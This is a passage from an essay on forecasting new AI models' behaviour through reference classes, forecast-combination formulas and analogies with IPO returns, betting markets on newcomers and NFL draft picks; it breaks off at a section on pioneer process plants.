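Analogies can still help if forecasters handle them systematically. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a method in which experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the target, and match each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast, usually by averaging the recalled cases with weights based on similarity, according to *Forecasting* (2020), an overview of the field. Suppose an expert rates three past AI launches 8, 5 and 2 out of 10 for similarity, and only the most similar one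 led to a serious incident. The forecast probability of a serious incident is then 8/(8 + 5 + 2), or 53%, which shows that a single case can dominate the answer.

Green and Armstrong had experts predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because experts with more relevant experience might have done better under any method. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

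A later test found a much smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two new government programs in an EU country, one that subsidized laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. The experts answered five questions, such as what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop. Twenty used unaided judgment. Another 20 recalled and rated analogies, but made the final forecasts themselves. Their forecasts were on average 8.4% more accurate than those of the unaided group.

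The experts who used analogies recalled only about one each. Those who recalled two or three, or whose analogies were very similar to the case they were forecasting, tended to be more accurate, which fits Green and Armstrong's result. The unaided experts were overconfident, with 90% ranges that contained the true answer only 38% of the time.

Discussion seemed to help far more than analogies alone. Ten experts who revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers improved on unaided judgment by 27%. Five experts who met over dinner, compared analogies aloud and agreed on a forecast improved by 54.4%. The dinner result contradicts Green and Armstrong's finding on collaboration, but it comes from a single group. *Forecasting* cites a 50% gain for structured analogies and group discussion together, so that figure should not be credited to analogies alone. For a new AI model,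 the two experiments support asking several experts for two or more close precedents each, but not expecting a large gain from it.

### Choosing the class that gives the desired answer

A forecaster who thinks a new model is harmless can class it with software updates, nearly all of which pass without incident, while a worried forecaster can compare it with the first nuclear reactors. Each can then cite a base rate and appear to be following the data, even though the choice of class determined the answer. Critics call the resulting argument "reference class tennis." They add that the outside view has been shown to work mainly when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as when people predict how late they will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they finished in other years. A frontier model with new abilities is much less similar to its precedents.

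The best reply is to use several classes and publish the weight given to each. Suppose the question is whether a developer will withdraw or restrict a new model within 90 days. The following base rates are invented:

| Class | Base rate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer's releases | 15% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| All frontier releases | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| First releases of powerful technologies | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
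| Combined forecast | | | 12.5% |

A critic who thinks AI is more like other dangerous technologies might move 20 points of weight from frontier releases to the technology class, which raises the forecast to 17.5%. The two sides now differ by five percentage points, and both know the difference comes from how they weight these two classes. Any set of weights on these classes produces a forecast between 5% and 30%.

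A forecaster who publishes the weights can still manipulate the estimate by leaving out an inconvenient class, or by including overlapping ones so that the same cases count twice. In the table, for example, the developer's own releases are also frontier releases. It helps to choose the classes and weights before looking up the base rates, and to check how well the same mix would have predicted earlier releases.

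### Combining a class forecast with a trend

The forecaster often has a second estimate that doesn't come from a reference class. For example, on a test scored from 0 to 100, extending the trend in earlier models' scores might give a forecast of 70 for the candidate, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 10. The reference class might give 60, with a standard deviation of 5. The forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give each estimate.

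Call the trend forecast T and the class forecast C, with standard deviations σT and σC, and let w be the weight on the trend. The combined forecast is wT + (1 − w)C. If both forecasts are right on average and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined forecast (its standard deviation squared) is

V = w²σT² + (1 − w)²σC²

The best weight makes V as small as possible. The derivative of V with respect to w is 2wσT² − 2(1 − w)σC², and it equals zero when

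w = σC² / (σT² + σC²)

This is the same as weighting each forecast by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. A forecast with half the standard deviation gets four times the weight.

In the example, w = 25 / (100 + 25) = 0.2. The combined forecast is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62. Its variance is 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20, so its standard deviation is about 4.5, slightly lower than the 5 for the class alone. This is shrinkage again, because the formula moves the trend forecast of 70 most of the way toward the class average of 60.

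The starting estimate's standard deviation has to cover both the differences among the class's members and the uncertainty about their average. If the class holds five models whose scores have a standard deviation of 4.5, their average is uncertain by 4.5/√5, or about 2 points. Combining the two gives a standard deviation of √(4.5² + 2²), or about 4.9. Using 2 instead would make the class seem far more informative than it is.

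For misbehavior rates, averaging the logarithms of the forecasts is better because rates tend to change by multiples. Two equally precise forecasts of 0.1% and 0.4% then average to 0.2%, which is twice the lower forecast and half the higher one.

The formula is dangerous because its standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. If the trend forecast were 95 instead of 70, the combined forecast would be 67, and the standard deviation would still be 4.5. But a gap of 35 points is about three times what the stated errors would normally produce, so at least one of the forecasts probably rests on a bad assumption. For example, the candidate may belong to a new generation that the reference class doesn't represent. The forecaster should find out which assumption is wrong before averaging the forecasts.

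Kahneman and Tversky considered a related objection, that a forecaster who uses shrinkage will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many others as exceptional. Missing a severe AI failure may do much more harm than a false alarm. That justifies taking precautions even when the estimated probability is low, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate.

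### When the errors are correlated

Trend forecasts and reference-class forecasts for AI models often draw on the same measurements, so it is a strong assumption that their errors are independent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a sample of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress and found that 52 of 71 quantitative data points came from a single measurement program. If that program's test overstates what models can do, a trend forecast and a reference-class forecast based on it will both be too high.

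If r is the correlation between the two errors, the variance gains a term:

V = w²σT² + (1 − w)²σC² + 2w(1 − w)rσTσC

and the best weight on the trend becomes

w = (σC² − rσTσC) / (σT² + σC² − 2rσTσC)

With the same two forecasts of 70 and 60, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the trend | Combined forecast | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if the weight stays at 20% |
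|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 62.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 61.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 56.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the trend adds nothing. This happens whenever the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 5/10. A forecaster who still gives the trend a 20% weight does worse than one who ignores it, and also believes the error is 4.5 when it is 5.3.

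The trend gets a negative weight in the last row because its errors are larger than the class forecast's and strongly correlated with them. Under those conditions, a trend forecast above the class forecast suggests that both are too high, the trend more so, and the best estimate lies below both. Using a negative weight in practice would require an accurate estimate of the correlation, which a few dozen model releases can't provide. Since the correlation might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the forecaster in this example would do better to drop the trend, forecast 60, and keep the standard deviation at 5.

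## How investors misprice companies new to the stock market

A forecaster with a good reference class can still repeat the errors people usually make about newcomers. The stock market has a long record of such errors. Thousands of companies have held an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, and investors had to value each one before its shares had traded on an exchange.

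### The offer price, the first close and what came later

The offer price is what the first buyers pay for a share, while everyone else has to buy on the exchange. The company agrees on this price with its underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, shortly before trading starts. The first-day return is the percentage change from the offer price to the first close, the price at the end of the first day's trading. If a share is offered at $20 and closes at $23, its first-day return is 15%.

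A new share's market-adjusted return is its later return minus the stock market's return over the same period. If the share gains 10% while the market gains 30%, its market-adjusted return is −20 percentage points.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, maintains the best-known US figures. His *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) covers 9,253 offerings from 1980 to 2024, excluding banks, investment funds and shares offered for less than $5. The average first-day return was 18.9%. Over the next three years the shares returned 19.1% on average, which was 20.5 points less than the market and 8.9 points less than older listed companies with about the same market value and ratio of accounting value to market value. The previous edition (Ritter, 2025) covers 9,181 offerings through 2023 and has nearly the same gaps, 20.2 and 8.8 points. Most of the breakdowns below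 come from that earlier sample.

In money, $100 invested in the average new listing at the first close grew to about $119 in three years, while $100 in the market grew to about $140. Investors who paid the offer price did much better because they also got the first-day gain:

| Companies listed 1980–2023 | Three-year return relative to the market, from the offer price | From the first close |
|---|---|---|
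| All | −3 points | −20.2 points |
| Technology | +15.6 | −12.6 |
| Other industries | −13.6 | −24.5 |
| Sales below $100 million | −16.0 | −33.7 |
| Sales of $100 million or more | +13.6 | −2.8 |

The average offer price was about right, and buyers at the first close paid too much, judged by what the shares were worth three years later. New shares can therefore look underpriced on the first day and overpriced three years later.

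New technology companies lagged the market about half as much as other new companies, although they might be expected to be the most overpriced because their products are often the newest. In Ritter's newest figures, they lagged similar companies by only 0.4 percentage points. Much of their shortfall against the market comes from the internet bubble of 1999 and 2000. Without those two years, they trailed the market by 5.1 points, and those with sales above $100 million beat it by 13.7.

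### The shorter the record, the larger the shortfall

A company's sales in the year before it lists are a rough measure of its commercial record. Ritter sorts companies by those sales, in 2024 dollars, and measures the later returns from the first close:

| Sales before listing | Companies | First-day return | Three years later, relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
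| Under $10 million | 1,743 | 23.8% | −51.7 points | −34.1 points |
| $10–20 million | 645 | 28.5% | −36.5 | −19.4 |
| $20–50 million | 1,392 | 24.5% | −28.2 | −10.8 |
| $50–100 million | 1,388 | 19.1% | −15.4 | −3.0 |
| $100–500 million | 2,562 | 15.0% | −1.7 | +6.4 |
| $500 million and up | 1,451 | 10.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |

Companies with almost no sales trail the market by 51.7 percentage points, while those with sales above $100 million trail it by 2.8 as a group. Above $100 million, higher sales don't reduce the shortfall further. Data through 2024 show the same split. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), an interview with Ritter, gives shortfalls of 34.3 points for companies with sales below $100 million and 3.2 for those above it.

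In the interview, Ritter says the pattern makes sense because companies without much commercial success are less likely to be good investments. That explains why their shares should be cheap, but not why investors paid too much for them when they could read the sales figures in the prospectus.

Unprofitable companies trailed the market by 30.5 points and profitable ones by 12.7, but about three quarters of the unprofitable companies also had sales below $100 million. Among companies with sales above that level, the unprofitable trailed by 2.3 points and the profitable by 3.0, so losses made almost no difference. Among those with lower sales, the unprofitable trailed by 40.5 points and the profitable by 25.3. Investors seem to learn most from a company's profits when they have little other information about it.

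Some companies go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that has already sold shares to raise cash. Ritter (2026), in *Special Purpose Acquisition Company (SPAC) IPOs*, tracks 451 such mergers from 2012 to 2022. Over the three years from the first close after the merger, the shares trailed the market by 74.7 percentage points.

That figure exaggerates how much worse the blank-check route is. Two thirds of the mergers took place in 2021 and 2022, and Ritter's returns for them stop at the end of 2023, before three years had passed. Ordinary listings from the same period also did very badly, with those from 2021 trailing the market by 68.6 points, compared with 80.0 for that year's mergers. The better evidence against blank-check mergers comes from only 45 earlier deals, made from 2016 to 2018, which trailed the market by about 67 points on average, while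 ordinary IPOs from those years beat it by about 25.

### Why a low offer price is partly a payment

For 45 years, underwriters have priced new shares far below their first-day close on average. They could have corrected this by raising their prices, so they were probably not simply trying to predict the close. The economist Kevin Rock proposed in 1986 that issuers have to sell cheaply because of a winner's curse, in which the buyers who get the most shares tend to get the worst ones.

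Suppose half of all new shares are worth $120 and half are worth $80, and only well-informed investors can tell which are which. The informed investors order only the good shares, so those run short. An ordinary investor who orders 100 shares of each kind gets 25 of the good ones and all 100 of the bad ones. At an offer price of $100, the average value, this investor gains 25 × $20 = $500 and loses 100 × $20 = $2,000. At $88 the gain is 25 × $32 = $800 and the loss is 100 × $8 = $800, so the investor breaks even.

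Companies that need ordinary investors' money therefore can't charge more than $88. The average first-day return is 12/88, or 13.6%, even though nobody has misjudged the average value of the shares.

The first-day figures fit this account. Ritter finds that from 1980 to 2025 the mean first-day return was 19.0% but the median was 7.0%, and in about 30% of offerings the shares closed at or below the offer price. An investor who kept missing the popular offerings would have earned far less than 19%. A direct test would need records of who received shares in each offering, which Ritter's tables don't include.

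Underwriters may also set a low offer price to reward investors for revealing how much they want the shares. Before they set the price, they publish a price range and ask large investors how much they would buy. An investor who admits to wanting a lot of shares pushes the price up, so investors need a reason to be honest. Underwriters can give them one by raising the price only part of the way when demand is strong. This would explain why shares priced below the published range rose 3% on the first day, those priced within it 12%, and those priced above it 50%. An underwriter who only wanted to forecast the market price accurately would have noticed this pattern and corrected for it.

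By Ritter's count, companies and other sellers raised $1.19 trillion in initial public offerings from 1980 to 2025. They would have raised $250 billion more if they had sold the shares at their first-day closing prices.

But a first-day return also includes any error in the first closing price. In 1999 and 2000 the average first-day return was 64.6%, and over the next three years those shares returned 58.9 percentage points less than shares in similar companies. Much of the first-day gain in those years probably came from people overpaying on the exchange.

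### Why first-day buyers pay too much

Rock's explanation covers the offer price but not the poor returns that follow. In 1977, the economist Edward Miller suggested that such returns occur because optimists set the price when investors disagree about a share and pessimists can't easily bet against it.

Suppose investors' valuations of a new company are spread evenly from $60 to $140, and there are enough shares for a quarter of these investors. The most optimistic quarter buy them, and the price is $120, although the average valuation is $100. A year later the company has a track record, and valuations run from $90 to $110. The average is still $100, but the price falls to $105, so the buyers have lost 12.5% without any bad news.

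If Miller's explanation is right, the shortfall should be worst for companies that investors have the least evidence about, and it is worst for companies with few sales. The timing fits too. New shares did 1.0 point better than similar companies in their first six months, then 4.1 points worse in the next six and 6.4 worse in the second year. Founders, employees and early investors usually can't sell for about 180 days, so many more shares become available in the second half of the first year. Avantis Investors' *Beyond the Hype* (2026) objects that the end of this restriction can't explain underperformance that lasts beyond a year. But Miller's explanation doesn't depend on the restriction ending, because investors' opinions can take years to converge.

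Blank-check mergers provide a further hint. Shareholders can take their money back instead of keeping shares in the merged company, and in the average merger from 2017 to 2025 they did so for 68% of the shares. Those who stayed were presumably the optimists. *SPACs* (Gahng, Ritter and Zhang, 2023) found that people who bought into the blank-check companies at the start earned very high returns, while public investors in the merged companies did very badly. But the shareholders who left may simply have known more about the business.

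Very expensive shares should be another good test, but the evidence is poor. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, using Ritter's data, reports that companies trading above 40 times their annual sales later trailed the market by 58.5 points, whereas Schwab's figure is 15.4. The figures may differ because one calculation uses the first closing price, which would pick out shares that had just jumped, and the other uses the offer price. Such companies are also rare. According to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap*, there were only 14 among 4,110 large IPOs, and 12 of them trailed the market.

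Miller's account also suggests that shares with the biggest first-day jumps should do worst afterwards. If first-day and later returns were unrelated, Ritter's averages would imply a return of about 42% from the offer price (1.189 × 1.194 = 1.42). The actual return was 36.5%, so big jumps did tend to precede poor returns. Without the bubble years, though, the expected return is 44.8% and the actual return is 44.2%, so the relationship almost disappears.

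Companies may list when valuations are high, leaving investors with low returns, as Loughran, Ritter and Rydqvist (1994) argued in *Initial Public Offerings* using evidence from many countries. Some years fit this explanation very well. The 677 companies that listed in 1996, the busiest year, trailed the market by 56.8 points, and the 66 that listed in the quiet year of 2002 beat it by 39.0. But the 510 companies that listed in 1993 trailed by only 8.7 points, while the 38 that listed in 2022 trailed by 61.4. Because results vary so much by year, 9,253 offerings provide much less evidence than 9,253 independent cases would.

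The strongest objection to all these explanations is that small, highly valued companies do badly whether or not they are new. Comparing new companies with similar ones cuts the average shortfall from 20.5 points to 8.9. In the 2025 edition, offerings from 1999 and 2000 make up 9% of the total but account for about 63% of the shortfall against similar companies. Without them, that shortfall is 3.6 points. Even this may not be due to newness. Avantis Investors points out that Ritter doesn't match companies on profitability, and many new ones lose money.

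The reply works less well for companies with small sales. Companies with sales of no more than $50 million lagged similar companies by 10.9 percentage points if they listed from 1980 to 1995, and by 32.5 if they listed from 1996 to 2023. Those with larger sales came within about three points of similar companies in both periods. So it seems that being new to the stock market matters little by itself, and that investors most overprice companies that have sold little so far.

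### Anthropic's first two weeks

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest IPO on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher, at about $97, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week they had fallen below the offer price (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above it (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026).

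The 17% first-day gain was close to the historical average, but on an offering this large it came to about $14 billion, more than the $13.1 billion total for all 90 companies in Ritter's data that listed in 2025. By December 4, investors who bought at the offer price were up 45%. Those who bought at the first day's closing price were up about 24%, after being down more than 14% at one point.

Anthropic also had a much longer record than most newcomers. Its sales were well over $1 billion a year, and the 835 companies in Ritter's data with sales that high trailed the market by only 1.8 points. Private investors had already valued it several times, though their valuations changed quickly. Euronext puts Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* puts it at $965 billion in a later funding round. The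 offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion.

The December price and the dip below $83 are not evidence for or against long-run underperformance, because two weeks is too short to test a claim about three years. Even one company's three-year result would be very weak evidence, because returns vary so widely. Among 8,883 companies that listed from 1975 to 2020, 37.5% lost more than half their first closing value within three years, while about 2% gained more than 500%. This distribution implies a standard deviation of very roughly 190 percentage points, about nine times the average shortfall. Measuring the average with a standard error of 10 points would require around 350 listings, even if they were all independent.

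Choosing a different AI company would also have given a different impression. Shares of the chipmaker Cerebras rose 68% on their first day of trading in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026).

### What carries over to AI models

The most useful lesson for judging AI models is that a shorter record calls for a larger correction. A minor successor to a widely used model resembles a company with $500 million in sales, while a model with abilities that no earlier model had is more like a company with under $10 million. Impressions of the second model should therefore be adjusted much further toward the average for its reference class.

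Miller's argument also applies to early opinions of a model. The first people to adopt it are likely to be those who expected most from it. A forecaster should also look for the views of people who tried it briefly and went back to the old one, since they may never write a review. The comparison with similar companies suggests another check. If a new model causes a string of incidents in its first month, the forecaster should find out whether older models doing the same work had just as many.

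Knowing why a number was published also helps in interpreting it. An offer price often includes a discount to compensate buyers, so it isn't purely an estimate of value. Likewise, a developer may rate a model as high-risk to trigger stronger safeguards as a precaution, without expecting serious harm.

The size of investors' errors can't be used to estimate how far off forecasts of AI behavior will be. Share prices depend on profits, interest rates and competitors, and a model that misbehaves can still make its developer a lot of money, so the 45% rise in Anthropic's shares provides almost no information about how often Claude will delete someone's files.

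Investors overestimated how much money companies with little record would make, but this doesn't show that forecasters underestimate how much new AI models will misbehave. Betting odds on newcomers are a closer comparison because each bet settles on a specific result.

Finally, investors have years to correct a share price. New companies' shares lagged most in their second year, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who waits more than a year for opinion of a model to settle will usually be judging one that its developer has already replaced.

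## How betting markets misprice newcomers

Researchers can test whether betting markets misprice newcomers by checking, across thousands of bets, whether newcomers won as often as their odds implied. This is harder to test with shares, because a new company's share price can take years to settle, and even then nobody knows exactly what the shares should have cost on the first day. A football match is over within two hours, and the score doesn't depend on what bettors expected. Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, add that a bet is simpler than a share, that returns on different matches are independent, and that far fewer facts are relevant to a match than to a multinational company.

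### Measuring an error in the odds

Suppose a football team that has just moved up a division plays away from home. The decimal odds are 1.60 for a home win, 4.00 for a draw and 5.50 for an away win, which imply probabilities of 62.5%, 25.0% and 18.2%. Dividing each by their sum, 105.7%, removes the bookmaker's margin and leaves 59.1%, 23.7% and 17.2%.

If the visitors win 17.2% of such matches, the odds are right, but people who back them still lose 5.4% of their stakes. If the visitors win 18%, the odds underrate them, and their backers lose 1%. People who back an underrated team can therefore still lose money, but they lose less than they would if the odds were right.

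Removing the margin also matters when researchers test whether odds are right. In *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, Hegarty and Whelan (2024) found that probabilities scaled in this way give good tests, while unscaled probabilities give biased tests.

### Promoted football teams

In Europe's main football leagues, the worst few teams drop to a lower division each season and the best teams from that division replace them. A promoted team has a long record, but it built that record against weaker opponents and often with different players.

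Deutscher, Frick and Ötting (2018), in *Betting market inefficiencies are short-lived in German professional football*, studied the German first division from 2002/03 to 2015/16. Betting on promoted teams made money at the start of the season, especially in away games. The researchers concluded that bookmakers underestimated how well these teams would cope with their new league, including its larger and often hostile crowds.

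Two of the three then helped to test the idea more widely. Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher (2020), in *Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets*, analyzed 25,564 matches from five leagues over 14 seasons, 2005/06 to 2018/19. Someone who staked the same amount on every match of each kind would have earned these returns:

| League | On promoted teams away | On promoted teams at home | On home teams facing promoted visitors |
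|---|---|---|---|
| England | −21.7% | −3.6% | +4.4% |
| France | −16.7% | −11.4% | −7.1% |
| Germany | +6.3% | −13.5% | −9.8% |
| Italy | −20.4% | −11.8% | −4.4% |
| Spain | −2.1% | −11.8% | −2.0% |

Bookmakers' margins averaged about 7%, so bettors would have lost about 6.5% if the odds had been accurate. Bets on promoted German teams did better than that in away games and worse in home games. In England, the profitable bet was on promoted teams' opponents.

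The German profit is also uncertain. Returns from betting on promoted teams in away games ranged from a 50.3% gain in 2015/16 to a 51.2% loss in 2018/19. If the 14 seasons are independent, the average return has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the profit is less than one standard error above zero.

Promoted teams playing away are usually outsiders, and bets on outsiders often do badly whether or not the team is new, so the heavy losses in England, France and Italy don't prove that bookmakers overrated newcomers there either. To separate the two effects, Winkelmann and colleagues compared promoted teams with other teams that had similar odds. Over whole seasons, promoted visitors won about as often as the other teams in those three leagues and somewhat more often in Germany.

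The contrast is sharper at the start of the season, when bookmakers know least. Where another visiting team would have a 20% chance of winning, the estimates for the opening matches imply that a newly promoted one won about 27% of the time in Germany but only about 14% in Italy. Both differences from 20% are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten.

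The German effect was significant in only three of 14 individual seasons: 2007/08, 2014/15 and 2015/16. Deutscher and colleagues' data included all three. In the three seasons after their data ended, the estimate was positive once and negative twice, and never significant.

Chance could account for most of this. Five leagues, 14 seasons and four kinds of bet (on or against promoted teams, home or away) give 280 start-of-season estimates. At the 10% level, about 28 of them should look significant even if every bookmaker priced every team correctly. Winkelmann and colleagues' tables contain 27. A later version of the study, *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (2020), used simulated seasons to make the same check across all the biases it covered. It found barely more periods with apparent errors than correct odds would produce.

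A newcomer can be hard to assess without being mispriced. A bookmaker who knows nothing about the promoted teams could still be calibrated by giving each one the average promoted team's chance of winning. Lack of information makes a forecast less precise, but it doesn't determine whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

### Longshots and horses that have never won

Bets on outsiders tend to return less than bets on favorites, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias. It is best known from horse races with pool betting, in which the track takes a cut of all the stakes and the winning bettors share the rest. *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019) found that a dollar bet on horses at even odds returned 85 cents on average, while a dollar on 30-to-1 longshots returned 63 cents. A 30-to-1 bet breaks even if the horse wins 3.2% of the time, so a return of 63 cents means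 that these longshots won only about 2.0% of the time.

The bias toward longshots is large at some American tracks and missing at others. Green and colleagues trace the difference to the forecast odds each track publishes in the morning. Where those forecasts make longshots look better than they are, bettors who trust them back the longshots, and professionals who bet later correct only part of the error. The bias doesn't appear in pool betting in Hong Kong, Japan or New Zealand, where tracks publish ratings instead of odds. Economists have also suggested that some bettors enjoy risk, overestimate small chances or bet at random, but none of these explains why the bias differs between American tracks.

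American team sports generally have the opposite bias. In *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, Krieger and Shank (2026) used National Football League (NFL) data to calculate the result of betting $110 on which team would win each game. Betting on the favorite lost $4.53 a game, while betting on the underdog lost less than a cent. A forecaster who lowered every underdog's chances, as they would at the racetrack, would make NFL odds less accurate.

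If a short record makes the bias stronger, the bias should be stronger in maiden races, which are for horses that have never won. Gramm and Owens (2005), in *Determinants of betting market efficiency*, examined 5,020 races at 18 US tracks and found that it was. The bias was also stronger in races with better horses, and weaker when people had bet more money or more horses were running.

The result for maiden races didn't carry over to Australia. Gramm, McKinney and Parker (2019), in *Late Money and Betting Market Efficiency*, analyzed all 14,854 thoroughbred races there in 2006, almost three times as many as the earlier study. They found the usual bias, with a slightly lower estimate for maiden races, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found the same effect of having more horses in a race. Maiden races aren't a pure test of newness in either study, since a horse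 may have run ten times without winning.

Peer-reviewed evidence on horses in their first race is hard to find, and the figures that circulate among bettors are weak. Talkin' Babies' *More on First-Time Starters vs Non-FTSers*, a newsletter post, covers 2,851 North American races for two-year-olds that had never won. Debut horses won less often than the others, but the returns were almost identical, at $1.50 and $1.49, presumably for each $2 bet. An analysis on the British betting site Geegeez, limited to horses below a certain price, found that bets on debut runners made a small profit, bets on horses in their second race lost nearly 10 pence in the pound, and bets on horses in their third race did best. Random variation is a likelier explanation for this pattern than bettors judging horses correctly at first, overrating them in their second race and underrating them in their third. Neither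 source gives a margin of error.

### Drafted athletes

NFL teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, mostly from college football. The worst team of the previous season picks first. Teams trade their picks, so each pick has a market price, although no one bets on a specific result.

Massey and Thaler (2013) used 407 trades of NFL draft picks to estimate the price of each pick in *The Loser's Curse*. They compared these prices with each player's surplus value, which is what a veteran of equal quality would cost minus what the new player earns. Teams used a price chart that valued the first pick at three times the sixteenth. But surplus value rose through most of the first round, and the last player chosen in that round gave his team more surplus value on average than the first.

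The researchers had expected this because people make predictions that are too extreme for the evidence they have. First-round players are the 32 most promising newcomers of their year, yet in their first five years they had more seasons without starting a game (15.3%) than seasons in which they were selected for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game (12.8%). A team that accounted for these figures would give up less to move up a few places in the draft.

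Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, found the same pattern in recent data but disputed that it was a mistake. They suggest that teams want the rare player who can win them a championship, and that early picks are more likely to yield one because results vary more at the top of the draft. In 2013 the Miami Dolphins gave up the 12th and 42nd picks for the 3rd. The two picks they gave up had 2.4 times the expected surplus value of the one they got, but the trade put the Dolphins 40% ahead in the expected number of elite players.

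Massey and Thaler had anticipated part of this objection. They reported that trading early picks for later ones gave teams more games started without reducing their chance of getting a player selected for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game, and that teams using this strategy won more games. But while Massey and Thaler measured exceptional players by Pro Bowl selection, Brill and Wyner count those whose next contract put their salary at least level with that of the quarterback Jared Goff. The dispute is therefore partly about what teams should want, a complication that doesn't arise in a bet on a match.

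If Massey and Thaler are right, NFL teams are too confident when they rank one newcomer above another. Teams don't overrate newcomers in general, since drafted players are usually worth more than they earn. The remedy is to shrink the estimate for each newcomer toward the average for newcomers.

### Patterns that come from searching

Anyone with a database of odds can test hundreds of betting strategies in an afternoon. If 20 useless strategies each have a 5% chance of looking significant and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Researchers are more likely to publish the strategies that look significant than the ones that don't.

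Vandenbruaene and colleagues reviewed 628 tests of simple betting strategies from 46 papers. The bets were on point spreads, which give the weaker team a head start so that each side has about an even chance. A bettor typically risks $11 to win $10 and needs to win 52.4% of the time to break even. The reviewers argue that with so many tests, a result should lie at least three standard errors from what chance would produce, instead of the usual two. No strategy was profitable by that standard.

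Strategies tested on few games also tended to look more profitable, as one would expect if many of the profits were luck. In one study, home underdogs in the playoffs beat the spread more than 70% of the time. Later researchers examined more playoff games and found no advantage in betting on home teams. Betting on home underdogs in the NFL regular season was profitable from 1973 to 1987, but in more recent samples these bets won less than half the time.

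However, a pricing error can be real but too small to profit from. In 20 of 22 tests, underdogs beat the spread more than half the time, though rarely often enough to cover the bookmaker's cut. A forecaster who wants accurate probabilities doesn't need to cover that cut, so these small errors are worth knowing about, but detecting them takes much more data than a single season's dramatic result provides.

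Deutscher and colleagues had a reason to look at promoted teams before they saw the data, which makes their finding more credible than one from a blind search. But their reason, that such teams are hard to evaluate, would have fitted equally well with a finding that betting markets overrate them.

### Testing a fixed correction

Suppose a forecaster wants to correct the odds on promoted teams in one league by using the average error in the other four. The estimates from Winkelmann and colleagues for the start of the season allow a rough test. Consider again a visiting team that would have a 20% chance if it were not newly promoted:

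| League | Estimated chance for a promoted team | Error if the forecast stays at 20% | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 24.2% | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| France | 21.5% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Germany | 26.8% | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Italy | 14.1% | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Spain | 23.7% | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The correction reduces the error in four leagues, but increases it so much in Italy that the total squared error rises by 27%. Squared error is the right measure because a wrong probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of its error. Each estimate has a standard error of three or four points, so some of the difference between leagues may be due to chance. Forecasters face the same difficulty in practice, since they have only noisy estimates on which to base a correction.

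A little algebra shows when a correction is worthwhile. Let μ be the true average error across markets, and let τ be the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Without a correction, the expected squared error in a new market is

μ² + τ²

A forecaster who corrects by an estimate of μ, with standard error s, replaces the first term:

s² + τ²

The correction therefore helps only if the average error, μ, is larger in absolute value than its standard error, s. In the football example, these are 2.1 and 2.2 points, so there is no good case for correcting. A fixed correction also can't reduce τ, the part of the error that differs from market to market.

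The same rule applies to AI models. A developer cannot estimate s from one launch. If its last model misbehaved twice as often as forecast, the next error could go the other way. Without a longer record of such errors, the developer would do better to keep its central estimate for the next model and widen the range to include half and double that estimate, rather than double the forecast.

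## How forecasts for new technologies have gone wrong

A correction to a forecast for a new kind of system is only as good as the record of past errors it is based on, and AI developers' records are short. Engineers, economists and drug regulators have longer records, which show how far the first plant of a new kind overran its budget, how well past trends predicted later prices, and how often a new medicine had dangers that its trials missed. Forecasters should treat these kinds of error separately because they differ in size and sometimes in direction.

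### First-of-a-kind plants

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) reports a study of 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada, done for RAND, a research institute. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had run at commercial scale. The researchers had 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages of the projects. They divided each estimate by the plant's actual cost, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted to build.

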